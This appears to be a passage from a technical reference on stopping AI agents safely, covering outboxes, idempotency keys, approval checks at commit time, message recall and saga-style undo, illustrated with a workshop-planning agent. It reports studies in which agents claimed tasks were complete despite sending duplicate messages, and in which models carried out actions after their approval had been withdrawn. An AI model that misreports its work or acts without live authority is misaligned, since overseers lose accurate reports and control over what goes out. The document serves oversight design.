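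An idempotency key lets the receiving service prevent duplicates. The sender attaches the same key to every attempt at the same action, and the service acts on each key at most once. When every service in Li's simulation accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs without any special instruction, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs where the first attempt was still on its way, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from retries whose first attempt had carried no key, and from two cases where the model changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1". So the outbox should create and keep the key rather than leave that to the model.

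Li tested timeouts and double deliveries, not restarts, but a restarted program has the same problem with any message whose outcome it did not record. Wang and colleagues note that the model also writes its request afresh after a restart, so a key computed from the original wording may not match. Reusing the old key with new wording can fail too, because the billing service in Li's simulation, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a known key that arrives with different content. An outbox avoids both problems if the relay resends the stored text and the key names the message's purpose ("workshop invitation, person 29"). Chang and Geng give a similar example in which an agent tries to pay the same hotel deposit again under a new key. Their checks should reject the second payment because they depend on which debt it settles.

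Whoever handles a stop can't rely on the agent to mention duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### One invitation, five places to crash

Suppose the relay is about to send the invitation to person 29. It marks the entry as "sending", hands the email to the mail server, waits for the server to accept it, and then marks the entry as "sent". The consequences of a crash depend on when it happens:

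| When the crash happens | What the outbox shows | What has happened outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outbox saves the entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| After saving, before release | Pending | Nothing |
| After the relay writes "sending", before the server accepts | Sending | Nothing |
| After the server accepts, before the relay writes "sent" | Sending | The invitation has gone |
| After the relay writes "sent" | Sent | The invitation has gone |

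The relay can't distinguish the third row from the fourth. No ordering of the steps fixes this, because the mail server and the outbox are separate systems, and a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other is. If the mail service honours idempotency keys, the relay can send again, and person 29 gets one invitation either way. Ordinary email doesn't guarantee this, because the receiving server doesn't have to discard a second copy, even though each message has an identifier.

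Without keys, someone has to choose between risking a duplicate message and risking a missing one. A second copy of an invitation is a minor embarrassment, but if the invitation never arrives, the workshop may lose a participant, so resending seems right. A duplicate payment is usually worse than a missing one. Cordon does not resend a dispatched message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

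A key is also much less useful if the principal has changed its mind. Resending under the same key ensures that person 29 gets exactly one invitation, but if the workshop has been cancelled, they should get none. The research group then needs to find out whether the first attempt went through, for example by checking the mail server's log. An empty search of the Sent folder doesn't settle this, because the first attempt may still be on its way. In Li's simulation, the search results were also two minutes out of date. Until the group knows, it should count person 29 among the people who may have received an invitation.

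### What an outbox cannot hold back

Many tasks can't finish unless some messages go out early. The workshop agent can't fix a date without asking the speakers, so the task will never be settled if its question waits in the outbox until then. Gray described the same difficulty in 1981, using the example of a travel agent who has to negotiate with airlines, hotels and car rental companies. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each booking is a complete transaction for the company that takes it, and the travel agent can't abort that booking alone. Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles under this example".

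Holding messages also delays useful ones. An invitation that waits two weeks for the caterer gives people two weeks less notice, and its contents may go out of date. The system should check the facts again just before release. Chang and Geng's checks do this for proposals, rejecting a hotel booking that assumes a confirmed flight if the airline has since cancelled it. The system should likewise reject an invitation that mentions lunch if the caterer has pulled out.

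Like the external gate in *Stop Means Stop*, an outbox can't hold back messages that bypass it. Cordon's guarantees cover only the tools it can observe. It either blocks other tools or records that the agent has gone outside the boundary, and by default it cuts off network access for commands the agent runs. A less strict set-up might give the agent a browser logged in to the group's webmail, where it could send messages directly.

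Even a perfect outbox sends 40 emails one after another, so a stop partway through can still leave 28 invitations delivered and 12 waiting. But this can now happen only during the few seconds or minutes of the release, instead of at any point during several days of work. By then the plans behind the invitations should also be firm.

### Releasing messages in stages

A task that needs replies can still hold back most of its messages if the designer divides it into stages, each with its own release. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, do something comparable for data analysis. Their agent works in cycles of exploring, executing and validating, and each cycle commits separately. Later cycles build only on validated results, and the system throws away a failed cycle and tries again. Nobody outside is waiting for an answer in that setting, so the work supports the general structure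 but says little about messages. The workshop might use four stages:

| Stage | Messages released | Condition for release | Who is affected if the agent then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Questions to the speakers and the venue | The principal approves the wording | A few people who have answered a question |
| Bookings | Venue booking and catering offer | The speakers agree on a date | Also the venue and the caterer |
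| Invitations | 40 emails | Venue, lunch and speakers' travel are confirmed | Also up to 40 invitees |
| Publicity | 3 posts | The mail service has accepted all 40 emails | Also anyone who reads the posts |

In the original example, the caterer had not answered and the speaker's travel was not settled, so under this plan the third stage would not have begun. The group would have had no invitees to write to and no posts to cancel. It would still have had to handle the catering offer and the promise to the speaker, because the agent could not have made progress without contacting the caterer and the speaker.

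A simple calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the invitations go out at step $m$, and there is a chance $q$ at each step that the agent stops for good. The probability that it stops after sending the invitations but before finishing is

$$(1-q)^m - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose an agent planning an event has a 1% chance of stopping at each of 50 steps. If it is due to send invitations to 40 people at step 10, there is about a 30% chance that it will send them and then stop before the planning is finished. Moving the invitations to step 45 reduces that chance to about 3%, although the agent is just as likely to fail overall.

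The chance of stopping probably isn't the same at every step, and the timing of errors is another reason to wait. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, while the failure became visible much later, after a median gap of 67% of the run. Messages sent during that gap may well be based on the error. In 72% of the failed runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the failure, but usually no agent acted on it. The agent could naturally look for such evidence when it checks each message before release. These runs came mostly from question-answering tasks, and a language model annotated them, so the exact percentages may not apply to an agent that organises workshops.

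## Choosing to send, hold or cancel each queued item

Once the operator has stopped everything that can create new messages, someone has to deal with the messages already in the outbox and the scheduler. Often nobody can review them right away, so the software needs a default. It can hold everything, send whatever the principal had already approved, or cancel everything.

### The case for each default

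Sending approved messages carries out a decision the principal has already made. If the head of the research group approved an invitation on Monday, a crash on Wednesday doesn't change her reasons for sending it, and sending the rest gives the last 12 invitees nearly as much notice as the first 28. This default also works at two in the morning, when nobody is around to review the queue. But the user may have stopped the agent because the plan had changed, in which case the approved text is wrong.

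Cancelling everything ensures that no stale message goes out later. That makes sense if nobody can trust the queue, for instance if an outsider has taken control of the agent. But it also discards useful messages, and if the software erases the text and addresses too, the group can't tell who is missing an invitation. The law offers little guidance on this choice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies what an operator must preserve or when operation may resume.

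Holding is the usual default because it leaves both other choices open. The group can still send or delete a held invitation tomorrow.

Caution can also reduce how much work an agent completes. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that refuses an agent's action unless it finds a good enough way to undo it. They ran six models on customer-service tasks in three domains, and the average score rose in only 8 of the 18 model-domain combinations. For Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The score measures completed work, so it doesn't show how much harm the gate prevented. Holding an action for prompt review should reduce completed work less than refusing it outright, as this gate did.

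### Where holding does harm

Holding a message can cause the loss it was meant to prevent. If the workshop is cancelled, a notice sent on Monday doesn't help someone who travelled on Sunday. A warning about an allergen in the lunch has to arrive before people eat. Holding a payment reminder can lead to a late fee, and if the venue wants an answer by five o'clock on Thursday, not replying may mean losing the room.

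At Newcastle Hospitals, an English hospital trust, an approval step worked as a hold with no time limit and nobody watching it. The trust announced a review of 24,000 documents, including discharge summaries and clinic letters, because staff may never have sent some of them to patients' family doctors. According to The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters*, a second clinician had to sign off each letter, and any letter without a proper sign-off stayed unsent in a consultant's document folder.

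People can also lose track of held items. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, concerns the risk to patients who "drop off" the worklists in an electronic referral system. *Hospital discharge letter crisis a “risk to patient safety”* (Sharp, 2026) reports that a software fault in Jersey kept about 7,300 discharge letters from reaching family doctors. That was a failed delivery, not a hold, but in both cases the recipient can't tell a stuck letter from one that nobody wrote. A held message therefore needs a named person responsible for it, a place on a list that person reads, and a deadline for their decision.

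### Approvals that lapse before the action

An approved message may be safe to send only if the approval is still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out later.

Seventeen security advisories for OpenClaw and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code show that this goes wrong in real products, though the flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 cases, the program did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. In the other 5, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. In one of these, which closely resembles an email waiting in an outbox, an action in OpenClaw's queue still ran after the owner had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the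 fault is elsewhere.

For the main experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent either heard nothing, received a factual notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each model did 288 runs, half of them with a check at the commit point and half without. These are the runs without the check in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorised action:

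| Model | No signal (of 36) | Notice (of 36) | Status tool (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its runs as possible cybersecurity work.

The "no signal" results are partly built into the test, because if an agent cannot find out that the owner has withdrawn an approval, finishing the task is bound to be unauthorised. But ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT still finished without authority in 8 of those 14 and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet used it then in only 12 and Qwen never did. A notice worked much better, and most of Qwen's failures with one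 happened because it had requested the change before the notice could arrive.

A stopped agent can't read a notice, so another of Santos-Grueiro's tests is closer to the case of a queued email. In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, a person can approve an action some time after the model requested it, and the program then carries it out without rechecking the facts. In the test, the owner changed those facts after the model's request but before the program acted. All 28 actions in 23 runs still went ahead, and the model had no turn in which to object.

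Asking a model to make the final decision isn't reliable either. In a separate test, the model was given an explicit flag that the authority was no longer valid and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed in 207 of 215 flagged cases. GPT committed in only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless cases.

### The check at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority at the moment the action takes effect. Five things must hold, shown here for one of the workshop invitations:

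| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| A live approval of this exact action | The head of the group has not withdrawn her approval for person 29 |
| Current facts | The date and room are the ones she approved |
| Finished prerequisites | The venue has confirmed the booking |
| A matching request | The recipient and text are the ones she approved |
| A valid route | Nobody has cancelled this run |

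All five must belong to the same approval. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of approvals that might justify the action and $x$ is the current situation together with the proposed action, the condition is

$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\ \mathrm{Valid}(x, J)$$

where $\mathrm{Valid}$ means that approval $J$ meets every requirement by itself. Suppose the head of the group approves an invitation for 14 May. The date moves to 21 May, she approves a new version, and then she withdraws that second approval but forgets the old one. A program that checks each requirement separately would find a live approval (for 14 May) and a current date (from the approval for 21 May), and would send an invitation that nobody now approves.

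Checking approval and acting on it also have to happen as one indivisible step. In all 15 runs where the owner withdrew approval between the program's check and its action, the action still went through. If the approval record and the receiving service belong to different systems, the approval system can issue a single-use permit for one exact action, which the receiving service uses up as it acts. A permit with lifetime $\tau$ can still work after approval is withdrawn, but not later than $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after issue if each system's clock is accurate to within $\epsilon$. Most outside mail services probably don't accept such permits, but a relay can at least check approval immediately before handing over each email, instead of once for the whole batch.

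The check let no unauthorised action through, as expected, since the scoring applied the same rule. More usefully, agents could continue working after a refusal. GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for the live site. The check blocked all 12 attempts, and in 11 of them the agent published to a test site that had its own approval, as its instructions allowed. The check took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorisation step. It covers only the facts listed in the policy. The 18 tasks were synthetic, so the results don't show how often approvals lapse in ordinary use.

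### Whether an earlier approval survives the stop

The head of the group approved the invitations before the agent stopped. Whether that approval still counts on Wednesday evening depends mainly on why it stopped:

| Reason for the stop | Sensible treatment of the earlier approval |
|---|---|
| Crash, timeout or spending limit | It stands, but someone rechecks the facts |
| The user cancelled the task | It has lapsed, unless the user says otherwise |
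| The agent gave up over an objection | It waits until someone has read the objection |
| The principal withdrew the agent's authority | It has ended, and sending needs a new approval |

The record should also distinguish a refusal from a question that nobody answered. Joshi lists separate wordings for telling a model after a stop that an action did not run, that it did not finish, or that nobody refused it. A colleague going through the outbox needs the same information, because an invitation that the head of the group rejected should stay cancelled, while one she never saw can be held for her to review.

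Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that reservations and copied credentials, as well as queued messages and scheduled posts, can remain in effect after an agent stops. They propose permanently ending the old authorisation and then having each receiving service refuse anything that relies on it. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and also when the authorisation was ended but the receiving service had no barrier. Ending the authorisation and adding the barrier together blocked the action.

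The design also protects work that has a second, independent approval. If the university's press office had separately asked for one of the posts, that post could continue, but only after the system had explicitly linked it to the press office's approval.

Standing permissions also need attention. In Anthropic's desktop app, a user can choose "always allow" for a tool in a scheduled task, and later runs skip most permission prompts for that tool until the user revokes the permission. If the user pauses the task and resumes it a month later, the old permission could still apply.

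Operators should therefore handle the message and its approval separately. They can lift a hold later, but revoking an approval is permanent, so someone would have to make a new decision. After a user cancels a task, it is usually safest to revoke the approvals and hold the messages. Nothing can then go out by accident, and nobody has to rewrite 12 invitations if the workshop goes ahead after all. The operator should place the hold before revoking the agent's mail access, in case that access is the only way to reach the queue.

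### Five questions for each item

A reviewer should first sort the queue by deadline, so that a message due in an hour doesn't wait behind 11 that can wait a week. For each item, the questions are then:

1. Does anyone still have authority to send it? If not, it stays unsent until someone does, however useful it would be. With an urgent safety warning, this means phoning a person who can approve it.
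2. Is it still true? The reviewer checks dates, prices and names against their sources and not against the agent's notes.
3. Does it depend on work that will not now be done? "We will send the programme on Friday" may have been true when the agent wrote it, but the agent was going to write the programme.
4. Who is harmed by silence? This includes people outside the principal's side, who may have no other way to learn that something has changed.
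5. When does it lose its value? After that time, the reviewer should cancel the message and decide whether the recipient needs a different one.

Questions 1 to 3 come first because a message that fails any of them shouldn't go out as written, even if it is urgent. A message that fails question 2 or 3 often needs an edit, and the edited version needs its own approval.

### A rule for sending or holding

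Some messages pass question 1 but leave doubt about questions 2 and 3. The following rule for such cases is this reference's own illustration and not an established standard. Let $p$ be the chance that the message is still right, $L$ the loss if a wrong one goes out, and $d$ the value lost if a right one waits for review. $L$ and $d$ should include losses to the recipient. Sending now has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. Holding has an expected loss of $p\,d$, if the reviewer catches every error. So hold when

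$$p\,d < (1-p)\,L$$

Here are two cases in which review takes a day:

| | Reminder | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is still right ($p$) | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Value lost by waiting a day ($d$) | 50 | 20 |
| Loss if wrong ($L$) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss from holding | 47.5 | 12 |
| Expected loss from sending | 10 | 800 |
| Decision | Send | Hold |

Rearranging the rule shows that sending is better when $p > L/(L+d)$. This threshold is 80% for the reminder and about 99% for the offer. The reviewer won't know $p$ exactly, but only has to judge whether it is above the threshold. *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar comparison for deciding when an AI assistant should interrupt its user, and also multiplies the harm of staying silent by the chance that the user needs help.

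Suppose that review takes three days. If value is lost at a steady rate, $d$ triples. Holding the reminder then costs 142.5, which strengthens the case for sending it. Holding the offer costs only 36, compared with 800 for sending it, so it should still wait. A deadline before the review ends can change the answer for the offer. If the other side will choose another supplier after two days, and losing the deal would cost the principal 1,500, holding the offer for three days costs $0.6 \times 1{,}500 = 900$, which is more than the 800 for sending it.

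Following the rule literally would then mean sending an offer that has a 40% chance of being badly wrong. It would be better to find a faster reviewer, since a one-day review would cost 12. Review time also affects the choice for the reminder. At 50 a day, holding it is better if review takes less than about five hours.

The simple rule leaves out the cost of the review and the reviewer's own mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes both in a rule for checking data extracted from documents. If a review costs $c$ and leaves an error with probability $r$, adding these terms gives

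$$p\,d + c + rL < (1-p)\,L$$

With $c = 30$, holding the offer is still worthwhile if $r$ is below about 38%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves $r$ at 40%, so holding costs 842, which is more than sending the offer immediately.

A long queue makes it harder to review everything. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a reviewer with time for only $k$ reviews minimizes losses by choosing the $k$ cases in which review prevents the most loss. Here, reviewing the offer would prevent much more loss than reviewing the reminder. *Queue & AI* (2026) also accounts for the delay each review causes for the items behind it, so a busy reviewer should let more low-risk drafts through unchecked.

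### Expiry times and held queues released later

Releasing a held message months later without checking it can cause harm. On 14 February 2019, a server at Syniverse, a company that carries text messages for mobile operators, failed with texts still in its queue. When the server came back into use on 7 November, it sent them. *The Secret Life of a Text Message* cites a figure of more than 168,149 messages, and Syniverse later said its initial count had been too low. One recipient got a text from a friend who had died in February, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Months later, thousands of people reportedly received undelivered text messages*.

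Syniverse normally deletes undelivered texts after 24 to 72 hours, but that evidently didn't happen on the failed server. An outbox should check whether each message has expired just before sending it, because a separate clean-up program may have stopped along with everything else.

Other software releases a backlog by design. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, lets an operator suspend a repeating job. According to its documentation page *CronJob*, missed runs start immediately when the operator lifts the suspension, unless the job has a starting deadline, in which case the system skips any run that would start too late. The page gives the example of a backup that may start up to eight hours late. If a scheduler treated the workshop's posts like jobs without a deadline, "Registration is open" and "Last few places" could appear in the same minute after a two-week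 pause.

Anthropic's desktop app, by contrast, starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes after missing scheduled runs. That run is for the most recent time missed in the past seven days, and the app discards anything older. According to the documentation, a task set for 9am might run at 11pm. Keeping only the latest run suits a daily summary, but not invitations to 12 different people. Scheduled tasks within a Claude Code session also have a seven-day limit, and Anthropic says tasks past it generally don't come back when a user resumes the session.

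Each held message should have its own expiry time, after which the software cancels it. If the message is a warning or a cancellation notice, the software should also alert a second person well before it expires, because failing to send it could cause harm.

Before releasing a backlog, the operator should delete expired items, ask the five questions again about the rest, and send a few before sending them all. Recipients also need time to deal with what arrives. In Newcastle, the local doctors' committee told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that it feared the unsent documents would create extra unfunded work for practices.

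### The workshop's 12 invitations and 3 posts

Suppose the workshop agent reached its spending limit at four o'clock on Wednesday, and the group still wants to hold the event. The head of the group approved the invitations and posts on Monday, so her approval still applies if the details in them are still correct. She can review the queue at eight on Thursday morning. The invitations include a promise of lunch, but the caterer hasn't answered. One invitee has to apply for a travel grant by midnight on Wednesday.

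| Item | Still true? | Unfinished work behind it | Harm from silence | Loses its value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 invitations | Except perhaps the lunch | Catering | Slightly less notice | Gradually | Hold until Thursday morning |
| Invitation to the grant applicant | Except perhaps the lunch | Catering | No grant | Wednesday midnight | Phone the head of the group, remove the lunch, send tonight |
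| Post for Thursday, 9am: "Registration is open" | No, the form doesn't work yet | Registration form | Little | In about a week | Hold, then release once the form works |
| Post for next Tuesday, naming the speaker | Uncertain | Her travel | Little | A week before the event | Hold until her travel is settled |
| Post for the following Friday: "Last few places" | Nobody can know yet | Registrations | None | When registration closes | Cancel, and write a new one if it becomes true |

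A colleague should pause the Thursday post in the scheduler on Wednesday and not rely on the hour between eight and nine.

For the 11 ordinary invitations, suppose $p$ is 0.7, each day's delay is a loss of 5 per invitation and a wrong invitation is a loss of 40. The expected loss per invitation is at most 3.5 for holding until Thursday and 12 for sending now, so they should wait. If nobody could review them until Sunday, the expected loss from holding would rise to 14, and sending would be slightly better. However, one review covers all 11, because they share the same text and doubt about lunch, and even a busy colleague could probably find ten minutes for it before Sunday.

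If the user had stopped the agent because the workshop had been called off, the group would need to cancel all 15 items and write a new message to the 28 people who already have an invitation.

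## Recalling or correcting what has already gone out

If the group calls off the workshop, the 28 delivered invitations are harder to deal with than the messages not yet sent. Sometimes the group can recall a message, which means removing or disabling it after it is sent. Otherwise the group has to compensate, usually by sending a correction. The choice depends mostly on the channel and how much time has passed.

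### One invitation on its way to a reader

An emailed invitation passes through several computers before anyone reads it:

| Where the invitation is | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|
| In the drafts folder or the agent's outbox | Anyone with access to it |
| In a short delay after someone presses Send | The sender, for a few seconds |
| On the sender's mail server, waiting for a set time | The sender, if the server offers a way to cancel, or else an administrator |
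| In that server's queue because the recipient's server isn't answering | Usually only an administrator |
| Accepted by the recipient's server | Nobody on the sending side |
| In the recipient's mailbox, unread | The sender, but normally only within one organisation |
| Read | Nobody |

RFC 5321, the standard for transferring email between servers, defines when the handover in the fifth row happens. The sending server transmits the text, and the receiving server replies with code 250, which makes it responsible for delivering the message or reporting a failure. The standard has no command for recalling the message.

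If the recipient's server is down, the sending server keeps retrying, typically for several days. An invitation sent on Monday may therefore still be queued on Wednesday, so it is worth asking an administrator to check before writing 28 corrections.

Gmail's Undo Send works by delaying the message before it leaves. The user can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, the email cannot be recalled, as the University of Michigan warns its Gmail users in *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

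This delay is useful to a person who spots a mistake just after pressing Send, but it helps little when an agent is stopped. If the agent sends one invitation every ten seconds, only about three are still within a 30-second window when the user presses Stop, and someone would have to click Undo for each. The Undo button is also part of Gmail's own interface, so an agent that sends through other software may not have it.

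### Cancelling on the mail server

JMAP is a standard for how mail programs communicate with a mail server. *The JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Mail* (Jenkins and Newman, 2019) gives every submitted email one of three states. "Pending" means that cancelling may still be possible. "Final" means that the server has passed the message to at least one recipient and can't get it back. "Canceled" means that no recipient will get it.

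A single email to 40 people therefore can't be cancelled for any of them once one copy can't be recalled, even if the other 39 are still waiting to be sent. The workshop agent should submit 40 separate emails, so that the group can still cancel the last 12 after the first 28 have gone.

To cancel a waiting email under JMAP, a program has to change the submission's state to "canceled" and check that the server accepted the change. If it is too late, the server returns the error "cannotUnsend". Deleting the email does not cancel its submission, so a colleague who deletes waiting emails while clearing up has not stopped them from going out. Deleting the submission record doesn't cancel it either, and it removes the entry that a program would need to do so.

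A server may still label a message "pending" after it can no longer be recalled. A server that doesn't support unsending labels every message "final" from the start.

JMAP can also report each recipient's copy as queued locally, delivered, permanently refused or unknown. "Unknown" covers a copy that the server has passed to an outside server without receiving any further report. The group should count those recipients among the people who may need a correction. A separate field shows whether the recipient's system displayed the message, but as Jenkins and Newman note, this doesn't guarantee that anyone noticed, read or understood it.

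A sender can also ask the mail server to hold a message until later. *SMTP Submission Service Extension for Future Message Release* (White and Vaudreuil, 2007) defines two ways to do this. HOLDFOR gives a number of seconds, and HOLDUNTIL gives a date and time. Each server announces the longest hold it accepts, and it must not release the message early. The extension adds no commands, so it has none for cancelling a held message.

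Suppose the agent submits an invitation on Monday with a hold of 259,200 seconds, or three days. The server will release it on Thursday even if the agent stops on Wednesday. The group can prevent this only if the server offers another way to cancel, such as JMAP, or if an administrator intervenes. It is safer to keep the invitation in the agent's own outbox and submit it on Thursday.

### Recall in Microsoft Exchange

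Microsoft Exchange, the mail system behind many organisations' Outlook accounts, can remove a message after delivery because the same organisation runs both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. In the older form of recall, the sender's Outlook sends a second message that prompts the recipient's Outlook to delete the original. This generally works only if the recipient hasn't opened the original and uses a suitable version of Outlook. The newer form, in Microsoft's cloud service, deletes the message directly from the mailbox, and administrators can choose whether it also deletes messages that people have read.

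Neither form of recall normally works on email sent to another organisation. For it to work, the outside server would have to delete its users' mail at a stranger's request, and a fraudster could use the same power to delete evidence. With the older form, outside recipients may get a message saying that the sender would like to recall the email, which is likely to prompt them to read it.

Suppose 6 of the 28 people invited work at the group's own university and have Exchange mailboxes there. A recall might remove those 6 invitations, but the other 22 people would need a correction. Any of the 6 who had already read the invitation would need one too, because deleting the email doesn't remove the date from their diaries, and they can no longer look up whom to ask about it.

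### Calendars, chats, texts and posts

Calendar invitations are much easier to cancel than ordinary emails. Under RFC 5546, the standard for exchanging them, the organiser sends a cancellation with the same identifier as the original event. The recipient's calendar program uses the identifier to find the entry and mark it as cancelled or remove it. A sequence number helps the program ignore an older update that arrives late. The organiser can also cancel one date in a series or withdraw the invitation from one person.

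The cancellation of a calendar event has to come from its organiser. If the agent created the event under its own account and the principal then closes that account, there may be nobody left who can send a cancellation that the recipients' calendars will accept. An agent should therefore create events under an account that the group will keep.

Other channels differ widely:

| Channel | How long the sender can withdraw the message | What may remain |
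|---|---|---|
| Gmail with Undo Send | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds | Nothing, if the sender is in time |
| Email through JMAP | While the server still accepts a cancellation | Nothing, if it succeeds |
| Email on a timed hold | No cancel command in the standard | The message goes out at the set time |
| Exchange recall | As long as the organisation's settings allow, within that organisation | Whatever the recipient remembers or copied |
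| Calendar invitation | At any time, through a cancellation | A cancelled entry or a notice |
| Scheduled Slack message | Until about a minute before posting, through Slack's programming interface | Nothing, if the sender is in time |
| Ordinary text message (SMS) | No recall | The message |
| Apple iMessage | 2 minutes (limit set in 2022) | Whatever the recipient has read |
| WhatsApp message | About two and a half days (limit set in 2022) | A note that the sender deleted a message |
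| Social media post | Before publication in the scheduler; usually at any time afterwards | Screenshots, reposts and notifications |

Companies change these limits, so a designer should check them again before designing a stop procedure that relies on them. The limits are also useful only if someone is available to act. If an agent sends an iMessage at midnight and crashes a minute later, its principal has one minute left to notice and unsend the message.

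For important messages, the agent should choose a channel partly by how easily someone can cancel what it sent. A calendar invitation suits a workshop better than an email giving the same date, and an SMS is a poor choice for anything that may change.

### Sagas: a counter-step for every step

When a task has several steps, the group also has to decide in what order to undo them. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) worked out a method in *Sagas*, a paper about database jobs that run too long to be a single transaction. They split such a job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and give each step $T_i$ a counter-step $C_i$. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps run,

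$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or the job stops after some step $j$ and the system runs the counter-steps in reverse:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, \; C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

A counter-step makes up for an earlier step but does not necessarily restore the state before it. It corresponds to compensation in Zhai and colleagues' class of compensable actions.

Suppose the workshop agent had completed these three steps before the group called the event off:

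| Step | Counter-step | Cost of the counter-step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a registration page | Take it down | Almost nothing |
| 2. Book a room for £600 | Cancel the booking | £120 fee |
| 3. Email invitations to 28 people | Email a correction | 28 people have to read a second email |

The saga undoes the original steps in reverse order, so it sends the correction first, then cancels the room and finally takes down the page. This order is sensible because the later steps rely on the earlier ones. The invitations name the room and link to the page. If the group cancelled the room first and wrote to people the next morning, 28 people would spend the night with an invitation to a room that someone else might have booked.

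The group ends up £120 poorer, and 28 people have two emails about a workshop that won't happen. The group might not consider this saga successfully undone, although a database would record it that way.

The reverse order matters only when steps depend on each other, and even then a deadline can matter more. For example, if the venue will charge the full £600 after five o'clock today, the group should cancel the room immediately and send the correction as soon as it can.

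### Where counter-steps fail

A correction can arrive on time and still be read late. A rough model shows how much speed matters. Suppose each reader buys a train ticket at a steady rate of $b$ per day and, once the correction is out, reads it at a rate of $r$ per day. If the group waits $D$ days before sending the correction, the chance that a given reader buys a ticket first is

$$1 - e^{-bD}\,\frac{r}{b+r}$$

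The factor $e^{-bD}$ is the chance that a reader hasn't bought a ticket before the correction goes out, and $r/(b+r)$ is the chance that a reader who still has no ticket then reads the correction before buying one. With $b = 0.05$ and $r = 1$, if none of the 28 readers has bought a ticket yet, an immediate correction leaves about 1.3 of them with a useless ticket. Waiting two days raises this to about 3.9. An immediate correction that people read half as quickly, perhaps because the subject line is "Small update", leaves about 2.5. Real readers don't behave this regularly, but the group can control both the delay and the subject line.

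The counter-step can also fail. The venue's website may be down, the cancellation deadline may have passed, or the correction may bounce. Software can try again, but at some point a person has to take over. After a stop, the principal may also have withdrawn the access the agent would need to cancel the booking. For each completed step, the record should therefore name the counter-step, its deadline and a person who can carry it out without the agent.

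Restarting the agent to make repairs brings back the problem of duplicates, because the agent could send a correction twice or pay a cancellation fee again. Each repair therefore needs its own idempotency key, separate from that of the step it undoes, and every retry should reuse that key.

Sometimes the reader has already acted on a message before the correction arrives. In the original saga design, the system does not try to notify other transactions that used a result before a counter-step reversed it. That may be tolerable in a database whose designers have planned for it. In the workshop case, the main person harmed is the reader with a non-refundable ticket, and neither the correction nor cancelling the room helps them. The group could offer to pay for the ticket if it has a budget and someone with authority to spend it agrees. Counter-steps written in advance are unlikely to cover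 every such loss.

### What agent systems can undo so far

Few agent systems offer anything like this. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27, or about 6%. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 had rollback, but 9.5% of those from 2026 did.

The figure of 27 probably overstates what is available for emails and bookings, because it combines three abilities: restoring the agent's own stored facts, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The survey doesn't count them separately, but Ding and colleagues say that undoing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests. The label was also hard to apply. In a sample of 236 works that two coders labelled independently, 19 were marked as including rollback by at least one coder, but only 11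 by both. Still, the low count is unlikely to come from ignoring the subject, since the survey's search was deliberately designed to find work on rollback.

None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state had gone wrong, or what resources it required. This gap matters more to someone choosing a system than the low count does, because a rollback feature with no reported success rate is hard to rely on.

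One of the surveyed systems, SagaLLM, applies the saga directly to agents. Chang and Geng developed it before they wrote *Mnemosyne*. SagaLLM pairs the steps of a plan with counter-steps, saves checkpoints and has separate agents check the work. Ding and colleagues point out that such designs assume that a counter-step exists and that the original state can be reconstructed, and that these assumptions fail when an outside effect is irreversible.

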